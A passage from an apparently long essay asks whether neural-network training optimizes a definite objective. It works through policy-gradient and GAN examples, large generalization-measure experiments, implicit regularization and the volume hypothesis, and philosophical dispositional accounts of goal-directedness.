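The update does have an objective in this task, however. It is the gradient of pq with the first entry multiplied by γ, so both returns rise from every start, and the negative of the return passes the test. The proof that the update isn't a gradient is therefore not evidence against the claim that training raises the reward. Nota and Thomas themselves note that an update can increase an objective without being its gradient.

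A separate example does count against that claim. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A in every situation. In the first situation, A earns 1 and the alternative loses 1. In the second, A loses 2 and leads to a reward of 100, while the alternative earns 2 and leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A is best. With γ = 0, the update uses only immediate rewards and gives both situations equal weight. The alternative's immediate reward is 4 higher than A's in the second situation, while A's is only 2 higher in the first, so training lowers p toward 0. The undiscounted return falls toward −99 and the discounted return toward −1, the lowest possible value of each.

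This harmful update is a gradient, as is any smooth update of a single parameter. It equals −2p(1 − p), the derivative of −2p with respect to the parameter. So training raised the return in one task with an update that isn't a gradient, and lowered it in another with one that is. If the variation class contains both tasks, "training raises the return" fails, with or without discounting. Some other schema might still pass, because Nota and Thomas don't show that training with this update ever returns to weights it has left.

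Nota and Thomas also limit their theorem to the average update under the current policy, with exact estimates of future reward. Complete algorithms add other terms or reuse old data. PPO, one of the most popular, follows the gradient of a substitute objective computed from a fixed batch. Nota and Thomas also mention temporal-difference learning, which improves an estimate of future reward by moving it toward the next reward plus the estimate at the next situation. Its average update isn't generally a gradient either, but with linear estimates and some standard assumptions it converges to a unique point, so some function decreases along the way. With nonlinear estimates, such as neural networks, it can diverge.

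### Two networks with opposed losses

A training rule has no objective in the test's sense if its runs cycle. Training a generative adversarial network can produce such cycles. One network, the generator, produces artificial examples such as images, and another, the discriminator, scores examples to separate real from artificial ones. Each network has its own loss, and lowering one tends to raise the other.

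Suppose every real example is the number 0, the generator always outputs its single weight a, and the discriminator gives an example z the score bz. The artificial example's score minus the real example's score is then ab. Training changes b to increase this difference and a to decrease it, so under gradient flow a changes at the rate −b and b at the rate a. The cross-derivatives of these rates are −1 and 1. Starting from (a, b) = (1, 0), the weights move around the circle a² + b² = 1 and return to their starting point after time 2π.

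Like the two-weight network that alternated between two points at a learning rate of 1.2, this run keeps returning to the same weights, so no function of the weights can keep falling along it. A function that never rises along the run must be constant on the whole circle, as a² + b² is. The generator's stated loss, ab, rises and falls between −0.5 and 0.5 twice in each circuit, and the discriminator's, −ab, does the reverse. This cycling doesn't need large steps, as the alternation did, or randomness, as noise-driven loops do.

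Each network does have an objective if the other stays fixed. With b held at 1, a falls steadily, and so does the generator's loss. Whether the process has an objective therefore depends on whether it means training one network or both. Training either network alone passes the test with its stated loss, treated as a schema that takes the other network's weights as an input, but no function passes the test for training both together.

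Finite steps change the result. If both weights take a gradient step at once, a² + b² grows by a factor of 1 + η² each time, so the weights spiral outward and −(a² + b²) falls at every step. Taken literally, the test then implies that training has an objective, which is to make both weights large, even though this is not part of either network's loss and the effect can be made arbitrarily slow by lowering the learning rate. If the networks instead update in turn, with b responding to the new value of a, the quantity a² + b² − ηab stays exactly constant and the weights stay near the circle. The test therefore gives different results for two programs that differ only in the order of their updates.

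Damping also removes the cycle. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe momentum methods as a motion that preserves a kind of energy plus a force that drains it, and the two-player example has only the energy-preserving motion. With weight decay added, a moves at the rate −b − λa and b at the rate a − λb, so a² + b², the squared distance to the balance point (0, 0), falls at the rate 2λ(a² + b²) from every start. The weights spiral in to that point, where the generator reproduces the real data and the discriminator gives every example the same score. Although the distance falls steadily, both networks' stated losses still rise and fall on the way there.

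## The stated loss against the implicit regularizer

Most training involves one network and one loss, so the cycles of the two-player example don't arise. The main candidates for what such training optimizes are the stated loss and the implicit regularizers. Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems, tiny networks and experiments that changed one setting at a time. Testing across a broad variation class requires experiments that change several settings at once.

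### Thousands of networks at one loss

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained image classifiers with every combination of three values for seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimizer and dropout. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, and repeats brought the total above 10,000. For each network they measured the generalization gap, which is how much worse it did on new images than on its training images. They then checked whether about 40 other quantities ranked the networks in the same order as the gap.

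The correlation between a quantity and the gap is 1 when both order every pair of networks the same way, and −1 when they order every pair in opposite ways. Each column of the table except the last compares networks that differ only in that column's setting.

| Measured after training | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Weight decay | Average over all seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.833 | −0.718 | 0.526 | −0.669 | −0.341 |
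| Size of the weights | −0.516 | 0.174 | 0.330 | 0.124 | 0.052 |
| Sensitivity to changes in the weights | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.741 | 0.516 |
| Training loss | −0.402 | 0.140 | 0.390 | 0.232 | 0.147 |

Sensitivity here means how small a change in the weights, relative to their size, can push the training error past 10%. Jiang and colleagues call this sharpness, but it isn't the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

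In the small regression examples, training ended at the solution closest to the starting weights. Here, the networks that ended further from their starting weights usually had a smaller gap. More dropout and higher learning rates also reduced the gap, so they probably moved the weights further. Jiang and colleagues suspect that dropout also makes the weights larger. If so, neither distance nor size stays low once the variation class includes dropout.

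By design, the loss was the only function that was equally low in all the networks. Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01, and Jiang and colleagues discarded the few networks that never got there. Otherwise, they explain, the loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap, because networks that train faster would have fitted their data more closely. Since the experiment fixed the loss, it can't show that training optimizes the loss. It does show that the final loss doesn't determine the gap, which varied widely among these networks.

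These correlations show how well a quantity predicts performance on new images, while the test checks whether training lowers the quantity. If training brought some function to exactly the same low value in every network, that function would be perfectly robust but could not predict which networks perform better. A quantity's correlation with performance is therefore not evidence for or against it as a candidate objective. A good predictor has to end at different values under different settings, which at least suggests that any objective built from it would need those settings as inputs.

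Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argue that a theory should be judged by its worst performance across the situations it is supposed to cover, which is also the standard in the strict version of the test. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3, and trained ten networks with different seeds for each setting. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings where it predicted the wrong direction of change for every combination of seeds.

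The measures often failed only in particular settings. One measure based on flatness did well when depth increased from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, mostly on one of the two image datasets. Changing the width provided little evidence, because only 328 of 4,000 pairs showed a change in the gap larger than the random variation between seeds. The two studies also disagree about some measures. Those based on norms handled changes in learning rate best in the second study but not in the first, which used other ranges of settings and often used dropout. Dziugaite and colleagues also trained every network to the same loss, so their results don't test the loss either. Later work has not resolved these problems, and *Position* (2025) argues that many of the measures are fragile.

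### Many seeds

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied the settings less and the seeds more. They trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seed determined the starting weights and the contents of the batches, and everything else stayed the same. Each run took 143,000 steps and made about one pass through 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the loss on each batch estimated the expected loss on new text.

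The loss spiked in only two of the fifty runs, both at the largest model size, and those two runs also ended with unusually low accuracy. At this level of detail, the stated loss passes the test only if the test tolerates occasional failures. The size of the weights behaved less uniformly. In the stable runs of the largest model, it fell during one stage of training that the two unstable runs never went through.

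Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is a worse candidate, because in all but the largest models it fell between about step 10,000 and step 100,000, well before training ended.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, give clearer evidence about the size of the weights. They trained 40 networks with different seeds on each of several tasks and used a statistical model to divide each run into a few stages.

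- **Photographs:** In all 40 runs of a standard image classifier, the weights grew from each stage to the next.
- **Arithmetic:** In all 40 runs of a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113, the weights shrank on leaving the first stage.
- **Photographs with an unstable network:** When Hu and colleagues removed two stabilizing features from the image classifier, the direction depended on the seed. The weights shrank slightly on one route out of the starting stage, which 29 runs took, and grew on another, which 12 runs took. One run took both.

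The claim "training shrinks the weights" would therefore pass the test on the arithmetic stage, and "training grows the weights" would pass on the ordinary image classifier, but neither passes on both tasks. The arithmetic runs are also evidence against the claim that training with many passes over the data minimizes expected loss on new examples. In those runs, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new examples rose, and the loss on new examples fell only later.

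### Path dependence

The fifty language models agree much less in their individual answers than in their overall accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For models of the same size trained with different seeds, κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of them.

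In the online essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger use "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. One aspect is variance across runs, which κ measures. Another is whether the training process has a "closed form" inductive bias, a rule for judging which of two finished networks is more likely just by inspecting them, such as favouring the one with fewer connections. Without such a rule, we have to work out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns next given those features, and so on.

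An implicit regularizer that picks out one solution is a closed-form rule of this kind. The theorem about a single ReLU neuron describes a case with no such rule. A rule could still exist when networks trained from different seeds differ, because it could rank many different networks equally. Low agreement between models would then show only that the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

Hebbar and Hubinger stay mostly neutral about how path-dependent real training is, and commenters gave evidence for both sides. One noted that language models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads, circuits that continue repeated patterns, at about the same point in training. Another pointed out that different seeds often give quite different results in reinforcement learning. This commenter doubted that one answer holds for all of machine learning and suggested judging each training process separately.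 Experiments by Hu and colleagues support this, since changing the architecture was enough to make training on the same photographs sensitive to the seed.

### Searching without gradients

The test can also vary whether training uses gradients. In 2019, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 13 optimizers, including two that didn't follow gradients, on one image classifier. All of them generalized far better than a linear model, and the paper attributed this more to the shape of the loss than to the choice of optimizer.

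Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further with guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. They also used Pattern Search, which improves the weights without calculating gradients. With small training sets, the only ones for which these methods are practical, test accuracy was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

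Suppose we train the two-weight network by guess-and-check, drawing a and b uniformly between −3 and 3 until ab is within 0.01 of 1. This takes about 410 guesses on average. The guesses are independent, so no function of the weights tends to fall from one to the next, and the loss jumps around until the search stops. If the variation class includes guess-and-check, every candidate therefore fails as a descended function. The optimizers share only their stopping point, at weights that fit the training data, so fitting the data is a selected property rather than a descended one.

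### What "training selects for low loss" claims

Writers on AI alignment often argue that if one algorithm would get a lower loss than another, training will favour the first. Critics on alignment forums object that this doesn't follow from the fact that the loss tends to fall. People often stop training early. A small network can also reach a much lower loss by learning from a larger network's outputs than by training directly on the data, so direct training evidently doesn't find the lowest loss the small network could reach.

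A loss with one weight shows the gap in the inference. Let L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w. This loss has its lowest minimum at w = −1.036, where it is −0.305, and a higher one at w = 0.960, where it is 0.294. Gradient flow from w = 0.5 reduces the loss throughout and stops at the higher minimum. The loss passes the test from every starting point, but the claim "training finds the weights with the lowest loss" fails from w = 0.5. So evidence that training robustly reduces the loss supports a claim about the direction of training. The forecast about algorithms also needs a claim about where training ends.

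Defenders of the forecast accept that training responds to both loss and inductive bias, in unknown proportions. They propose holding one fixed and reasoning about the other, for instance by assuming that a future model reaches a certain loss and asking which networks with that loss are easiest for training to find. Critics reply that nobody has shown training trades the two off this way. The defenders' proposal is one version of the combined answers discussed below.

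### The argument from one-way dependence

A more careful argument for the stated loss compares the effect of removing the loss with the effect of removing the regularizer. The regularizer here is the step-size term, (η/4)|∇L|², which the modified loss adds to the stated loss to account for finite steps.

1. As the learning rate η goes to zero, the step-size term vanishes, but training still reduces the loss.
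2. If the loss is constant, its gradient is zero. The step-size term vanishes, and the weights don't move.
3. The step-size term therefore depends on the loss, while the fall of the loss doesn't depend on the step-size term.
4. If one of two things that training seems to reduce depends on the other in this one-way fashion, the independent one is the objective and the dependent one is a side effect.

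If the premises hold, training optimizes the stated loss.

The two-weight network supports the first premise. Starting from (2, 1), the gap between the final a² + b² under gradient flow and under gradient descent shrinks from 1.458 at a learning rate η of 0.6 to about 0.003 at 0.01, and the loss goes to zero in every run. The number of steps has to increase as the learning rate shrinks, or the weights would barely move. The sharpness limit at the edge of stability also fits the pattern. As η shrinks, the limit 2/η grows until it no longer constrains training, and a constant loss has zero sharpness, so the limit never applies to it.

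Other implicit tendencies fit less well.

| Tendency | Does it vanish as steps shrink? | Does it vanish when the loss is constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Step-size term and sharpness limit | Yes | Yes |
| Drift toward flat solutions with label noise | Only if total training time is fixed | Only if every example's loss is constant |
| Decoupled weight decay | No | No |
| Ending at the solution nearest the start | No | No |

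With label noise, the number of steps the drift takes grows as 1/η², so its training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η) grows as 1/η. If all runs get the same training time, the drift disappears as η shrinks. If every run continues for as long as the drift takes, the drift happens at every learning rate above zero, and the first premise fails.

Mini-batch noise is also a problem for the second premise. Suppose the two-weight network has two examples with losses ab and −ab, and each step uses one of them at random. The average loss is then zero for all weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, however, every step multiplies a² − b² by 0.99, whichever example it uses. From (2, 1), a² − b² falls from 3 to about 0.00013 in 1,000 steps. This decrease comes from the losses of the individual examples, since their average is constant. A defender could take the stated loss to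 be the individual loss that the training code differentiates at each step, but the stated loss would then change between steps, and the argument would no longer pick out a single function.

Decoupled weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, regardless of the loss. With a constant loss and η and λ both equal to 0.1, the weights go from (2, 1) to about (0.73, 0.37) in 100 steps. With η a hundred times smaller and a hundred times as many steps, they reach about (0.74, 0.37). So both premises fail for decay. This strengthens the case for counting decay as part of the objective, because a tendency that persists without the loss is a better candidate than one that disappears with it.

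Preferences that exist even with infinitely small steps fail the first premise by definition. With the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², gradient flow always ends at the solution nearest the starting weights. If the loss becomes constant, every point is a solution, so the weights stay where they are and the rule still holds. The rule uses the loss only to determine which weights count as solutions, so the argument doesn't show that the rule is a side effect of the loss. The better objection to counting the rule as an objective is that it depends on the starting weights.

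The fourth premise is doubtful even for the step-size term. A person's tax depends on their income and not the other way round, but someone who maximizes after-tax income is still maximizing a quantity that includes the tax. Similarly, a process that reliably reduces L + (η/4)|∇L|² at practical learning rates still does so even though the second term would vanish as the learning rate approached zero.

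The argument also depends on an unstated choice of which variations to consider. Premise 1 includes infinitely small steps, and premise 2 includes a different loss. If the loss counts as part of the training process, changing it is an intervention on that process, not a variation of it. The intervention is good evidence that the objective includes the loss, but not that it excludes everything else.

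### The argument from equal loss

The case for the regularizer starts from the weights that the loss can't tell apart.

1. A large network has many weight settings with the same minimal training loss.
2. These settings behave differently on new examples, and training reliably ends at some kinds rather than others.
3. Since their loss is equal, the loss can't explain the difference.
4. So a regularizer explains it, and belongs in the objective.

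The two large grid experiments support the first premise and the first half of the second. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* adds that networks often do well on new examples even without an explicit penalty in the loss. An implicit preference of gradient descent is a natural candidate explanation.

The third premise conflates the final value of the loss with the whole loss function. Two solutions can both have zero loss while the loss around them differs, and gradient flow follows the slopes along its path. In the w₁ + w₂ example, the loss function and the starting weights determine the endpoint without a second function. The premise holds only for explanations that compare trained networks and ignore how training reached them. Hebbar and Hubinger's closed-form bias would be such an explanation, but they leave open whether it exists.

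The fourth premise leaves out the possibility that training has no bias toward particular solutions and finds good ones because most solutions that fit the training data generalize well. This is known as the volume hypothesis. In a network with more neurons than the task needs, a spare neuron has almost no effect if its outgoing weights are near zero, whatever its incoming weights are. Far more settings of a large network's weights therefore produce a simple function than a complicated one that needs every neuron.

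Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this into a theorem. They study a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those within fixed bounds that fit the data, which they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule. Suppose a network with d layers of w neurons can reproduce the true relationship, and the learner uses a larger network with D layers of W neurons. They prove that, with high probability, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most roughly proportional to wdWD/n, where n is the number of examples. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the larger network has about nine million weights.

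The bound isn't very informative until n is well above wdWD, and it omits constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem shows that a preference for good solutions can come from the architecture alone, and the result extends, with a weaker bound, to data in which an adversary has corrupted some of the labels. But nobody can run this learner on a large network, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent behaves like it.

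Whether volume explains enough in practice is unsettled. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* reports mixed results for matrix factorization, the kind of model in Razin and Cohen's counterexample. Guess-and-check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, and gradient descent is provably better in that case, but guess-and-check improves as the number of matrices grows. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile earlier experiments that used training sets of different sizes and got opposite results. They estimated how common good and bad solutions are in networks whose weights can take only two values. The advantage of stochastic gradient descent over random sampling shrank with more training data.

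An optimizer's implicit regularizer seems to matter more in some regimes than in others. Dziugaite and colleagues make a similar point with support vector machines, linear classifiers that choose the largest margin. If there are far more examples than weights, any linear classifier that fits the data does well on new examples, and the preference for a large margin adds nothing to the explanation. If the number of weights grows and the classifier still does well, fitting the data no longer explains its performance, but the margin can. Whether the equal-loss argument needs a regularizer therefore depends on which variations the argument has to cover.

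Where volume does explain the outcome, one could still write the preference as a function, such as minus the logarithm of the volume of weights that compute the same outputs as the current weights. This function depends on the architecture, and the preference for low values of it would remain if guess-and-check replaced gradient descent, unlike the preference for a large Euclidean margin. But training can favor solutions with low values without steadily lowering the function along the way, and nothing here shows that it steadily lowers it.

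### Combining them

The first argument shows that the loss drives the movement of the weights, and the second shows that the final value of the loss doesn't determine where they stop. A constrained objective could account for both, in which training reduces the loss while keeping some other quantity within a limit, such as 2/η for sharpness or 1/λ for Lion's weights. This is the best description where a proof supports it, because it explains cases that the stated loss alone doesn't, such as a Lion run whose weights start outside the limit. But the limit is specific to the optimizer, and it doesn't determine which of the solutions inside it a run reaches.

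Defenders in the forum debate propose reversing the roles, so that training minimizes the regularizer among networks whose loss is below some level. The grid experiments did something similar by holding the loss at 0.01, and no regularizer stayed low as the settings changed. Another problem is that training visibly reduces the loss from the beginning, and the level at which the loss would become a constraint depends on when someone stops training.

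Another combination ranks settings of the weights by loss, lowest first, and uses the regularizer only to break ties. This fits the two-weight network with label noise, where a² + b² keeps shrinking long after the loss has nearly reached its floor. But no single function of the weights can represent this ranking if the loss and the regularizer vary independently. Each value of the loss would need its own interval of numbers for the different values of the regularizer, and there are more values of the loss than there are non-overlapping intervals on a line. The test applies to functions, so it can't be applied to this ranking directly.

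A weighted sum L + κR, with a small weight κ on the regularizer R, is a function, but it only approximates the ranking. In the earlier example with a small penalty on w₁ and w₂, training ends at a loss of about 0.00005 because the weights are smaller there. Under the ranking, no reduction in the weights could justify any increase in loss. For label noise, the sum is the better description, since in both theory and simulations the weights move in response to L + λR.

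Loss-first also requires that training finish reducing the loss. A language model that makes one pass through its data stops with the loss still well above zero and, in most cases, still falling, so there may be no second stage for the regularizer to govern. Loss-first also needs a single regularizer for all the datasets in the class, and the theorem about the ReLU neuron rules this out for exact selection with the square loss.

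The remaining option is a formula that takes the training settings as inputs, such as Damian and colleagues' L + λR, where λ depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of label noise. This is better than choosing a new function for every setting, because the formula predicts how the outcome changes. For example, doubling the batch size should halve the weight on R, which an experiment could disprove.

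Adding inputs to a schema makes it less predictive and harder to check. A schema that takes the optimizer, the architecture and the dataset, and returns whatever function decreases during training, covers every training process that has an objective but predicts nothing about a new one. The remaining path length has the same defect. Even a more modest schema takes many runs to check. Testing every combination of three values for each of seven settings requires 2,187 runs, and Dziugaite and colleagues' results show that a good average over such a grid can hide a complete failure at one depth.

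A reasonable rule is to add an input only when the schema fails without it for variations that matter. By this rule, λ must be an input with decoupled weight decay, because the loss can rise throughout a run that starts outside the limits. Near the edge of stability, the learning rate must be an input. When the learning rate is small, there is no decay, and the question is about new seeds or starting weights, the stated loss alone does as well as any of the combinations and is the simplest. It is not enough to determine which zero-loss network training produces, and experiments with grids and seeds have so far not identified a second function that fills this gap in every case.

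## Dispositional accounts of having a goal

Suppose that, for small learning rates and any starting weights, the stated loss is the best candidate for what training optimizes. It still isn't clear whether training has the goal of lowering the loss or the loss just falls, as water runs downhill. Some philosophers think that to have a goal is simply to be disposed to bring something about. If they are right, lowering a function that would also have fallen in other runs is at least close to being a goal of training.

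### Desire as a disposition

Robert Stalnaker (1984) and Michael Smith (1987) both treat desire as a disposition to bring something about. In Stalnaker's version, someone who wants a thing is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true. A person who wants a beer and wrongly believes there is one in the fridge will go to the fridge, which would get them a beer if the belief were true.

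Gradient descent has something similar to a false belief, because each step treats the slope of the loss at the current weights as if it were the same everywhere. When the two-weight network starts at (2, 1) with a learning rate of 0.6, a constant slope would lower the loss by 3, from 0.5 to −2.5. But the loss is never negative, and it actually rises to 0.819. One could say that the rise doesn't count against the loss as the objective, because the step would have lowered the loss if the slope had been constant. For a mini-batch, the corresponding belief would be that the batch is typical of the data.

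This excuse is too broad because it works equally well for rival objectives. In the bowl L = ½(x² + 4y²), we would also predict from the slope of the squared distance x² + y² that this distance will fall at every step, however long the step.

Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, describes having a belief as being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. We can therefore infer beliefs and desires from behaviour only in combination. A walk to the fridge, for example, fits a desire for milk combined with a belief that the milk is there. In the bowl, the same path fits both a process that descends the loss directly and one that descends the squared distance with rescaled steps. With people, we can often tell such possibilities apart by watching what they do in other situations. Training only changes weights, so there is less other behaviour to check.

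### The same end from varied starts

An older group of accounts leaves beliefs out. They say that a system is directed toward a goal if it reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. Richard Braithwaite called the first of these features plasticity, and Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, still builds on his 1947 version of the concept. The philosopher Ernest Nagel used both features. According to Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel's definitions were:

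- Behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions.
- Behaviour is persistent with respect to a goal if the system can, within limits, adjust to events that threaten to keep it from the goal.

Nagel's example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays near 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, until the concentration returns to normal.

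The stated loss in the two-weight network satisfies both definitions under gradient flow. Runs from (2, 1) and (2, 0.1) take different paths to zero loss, and if someone changes the weights during a run, the loss falls again from the new point. Flint defines optimizing systems in nearly the same way.

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff wanted an exact account of how a response can suit its circumstances. A 1952 journal entry on ashby.info copies out his statement of the underlying problem, which is how blind atoms can obey physics and still take part in activities that look purposeful. His answer, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), was directive correlation. Let R be a response, E the circumstances at the same moment, and G a later outcome. R is directively correlated with E with respect to G if some earlier variable C has a range of possible values such that:

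1. Any change in C within that range would change both R and E.
2. The resulting values of R and E always form matching pairs, where matching pairs lead to G and mismatched pairs don't.

Sommerhoff called C the coenetic variable. Conant and Ashby use the same structure in their theory of regulation, where C becomes a set of disturbers. In their airport example, the control tower responds to the positions of aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and it has to secure the good outcomes among all the events that could happen there. A homing torpedo is a simpler case. If the target ship turns, its new course changes both where the ship will be (E) and, through the sound that reaches the torpedo, the rudder angle (R). Hitting the ship requires a different rudder angle for each course.

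Training satisfies this definition if the target output y is the coenetic variable. At weights (2, 1), the product is 2, so it must fall to reach a target of 1 and rise to reach a target of 3. The gradient step lowers both weights in the first case and raises both in the second. Swapping the steps would increase the loss in both cases. But a ball in a bowl also satisfies the definition, because tilting the bowl moves the lowest point and changes the ball's direction to match.

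### The ball in the bowl

The ball matters for training because people often picture gradient descent as a ball rolling down a landscape. Its behaviour is plastic, since it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, since it returns after a push. Yet hardly anyone thinks the ball has a goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel thought that if all of them counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous.

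Nagel therefore added a condition, following Sommerhoff, that independent variables must govern the system. Two variables are independent if, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment. Nagel doesn't make clear which variables must be independent, so Bedau tries six readings. The table applies each one to both the ball and training.

| What the condition requires | Ball in a bowl | Training | Bedau's objection |
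|---|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Fails | Passes with mini-batches | A pendulum on a rubber band that lengthens with the temperature passes |
| There are at least two independent restoring forces | Fails | Passes with weight decay | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The independent restoring forces are also coordinated | Fails | Fails | The kidneys and muscles fail |
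| Deflecting forces are independent of restoring forces | Fails | Fails | Most goal-directed systems fail |
| They are independent, except for any balance that the system itself creates | Passes | Passes | The ball passes |
| The causal link between deflecting and restoring forces is not simple and direct | Fails | Passes for a large network | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

Nagel meant his condition to exclude the ball, and it does on every reading except the one he proposed in reply to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. Woodfield rightly objected that in a working goal-directed system the restoring forces always balance the deflecting ones, so the two can't be independent. Nagel replied that only the system's own structure ties them together. His example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor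 from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

Training easily passes this version of the test, because if a programmer deletes the line that subtracts the gradient, any gradient is compatible with any change in the weights. But Bedau points out that the marble in the bowl passes too, since if someone shatters the bowl, deflecting the marble no longer produces a force that brings it back.

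On some readings training passes and the ball fails, but the resulting distinctions are odd. With mini-batches, any batch can come up at any weights, so the batch and the weights are independent. In full-batch training only the weights vary, so mini-batch training would have a goal and full-batch training would not. Counting the weights a and b as two variables doesn't separate full-batch training from the ball, since the ball's position also has two horizontal coordinates. Bedau replies to the rubber pendulum example that unpredictably varying the pendulum's length doesn't make it goal-directed, and random batches don't seem to make training goal-directed either. Adding weight decay is like adding the magnet.

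Nagel's further reason for excluding the ball was that he thought goal-directedness came from a system's internal organization, as Lee and McShea explain in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. A torpedo has several parts that respond to each other and turn the rudder when the sound changes direction, but the ball has no such mechanism. By this standard training is more like the torpedo, because a program calculates the outputs, compares them with the targets, works out the gradient and changes the weights.

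This makes having a goal depend on more than the path. A ball sinking through thick syrup in a shallow bowl moves almost exactly as gradient flow would on a loss of the same shape. If a program computing that flow has a goal and the ball doesn't, two processes can behave alike from every starting point and still differ in whether they have goals. Counterfactual robustness can't detect this difference, because the test depends only on how the function changes along each run.

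A process can be controlled by a program without being goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recounts Nagel's reply to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who explained goal-directed processes in terms of programs. Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex. A program controls the reflex, but it is not persistent, since the leg does not adjust if something gets in its way.

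Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's causes will exclude all the pendulums, and that the ball in the bowl lacks value because nothing benefits when it returns to the bottom. The same motion would serve a goal if the bowl and ball were an animal's organ of balance, or if people used them to check whether surfaces were stable. Bedau treats value as a necessary condition for having a goal, not a full definition, and allows that the condition can be met when someone only intended the behaviour to be of value.

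On this view, training has a goal because engineers use it, much as people use the marble to check a surface. But its usefulness to engineers doesn't determine which function is the goal, because they benefit from a low loss, from any implicit regularizer that makes the network better on new examples, and most directly from good performance itself. The view also has the awkward implication that a run someone starts by accident and never looks at has no goal, although it takes exactly the same path as a useful one.

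### When the response doesn't happen

Dispositional accounts also need to say which exceptions are compatible with having the disposition. The simplest analysis allows none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with solubility, which it associates with the claim that a thing would dissolve if put into water. Rudolf Carnap, Gilbert Ryle and many later philosophers accepted something close to this analysis. The strict version of the test has the same form, with training disposed to lower a function if the function would fall in every run of the variation class.

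Philosophers have produced several kinds of counterexample:

- A fink removes the disposition when someone tests it. C. B. Martin described the case in 1994. Suppose a device cuts the current in a live wire whenever something is about to touch it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if someone touched it. A reverse fink makes a dead wire live in the same situation.
- A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks the response. In Alexander Bird's example from 1998, which *Teleological Dispositions* discusses, someone swallows poison and then takes an antidote. The poison is still disposed to kill.
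- A mimic produces the response without the disposition. A steel cup with a small bomb inside would break if someone dropped it, but the steel isn't fragile.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen have defended the simple analysis against such cases, though *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that both defences fail.

In the bowl, a run that starts on the y axis with a learning rate of 0.6 diverges, and the loss rises at every step. If the process is gradient descent on this loss in general, the long steps look like a mask, since each step starts downhill but goes too far. If the process includes the learning rate, it isn't disposed to lower the loss from there, so there is nothing to mask. David Lewis's 1997 analysis supports the second description. To deal with finks, he asks what would happen if the object kept the intrinsic property that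 underlies its disposition. In training, the nearest thing to such a property is the code with its settings, including the learning rate.

The run may also destroy whatever disposition there was. Starting from y = 1, the gradient becomes too large for 32-bit arithmetic after about 260 steps, and the updates soon become undefined, at which point it is too late to lower the learning rate. This resembles a fink, because the run removes the tendency it was supposed to display.

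Many training programs contain the opposite, a rule that automatically reduces the learning rate after a period of poor progress. Suppose the rule halves the learning rate whenever the loss rises. From y = 1, the first step takes y to −1.4 and the loss from 2 to 3.92. The rate drops to 0.3, and the next step takes y to 0.28. Without the rule, the process is not disposed to recover. The rule supplies that disposition when it's needed, as a reverse fink does. If the rule is part of the process, there is no fink, and the process itself is disposed to recover.

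At the edge of stability, the rise in the loss is temporary. In the valley ½yx² − y, the loss climbed from −11 to about 163 before the oscillation shrank. Calling this a mask of the disposition to lower the loss is awkward, because the oscillation comes from the update rule itself, whereas an antidote comes from outside the poison. It is simpler to change the claim about what training is disposed to do. If training is disposed to lower the loss at the averaged weights while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η, the rises are part of the predicted behaviour.

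A training run can stall whether or not the process is disposed to lower the loss. In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero at (0, 0), so the run stays at a loss of 0.5. If someone moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1), training then lowers the loss to zero. The process is therefore disposed to lower the loss at (0, 0) but needs a small push to start, just as a soluble tablet in a dry box needs water to dissolve. If a ReLU neuron gives a negative w · x for every example, a small push leaves the gradient at zero, so the process has no disposition to lower the loss near those weights. The test counts both runs as passing, so it misses a difference that matters for predicting whether a run will recover.

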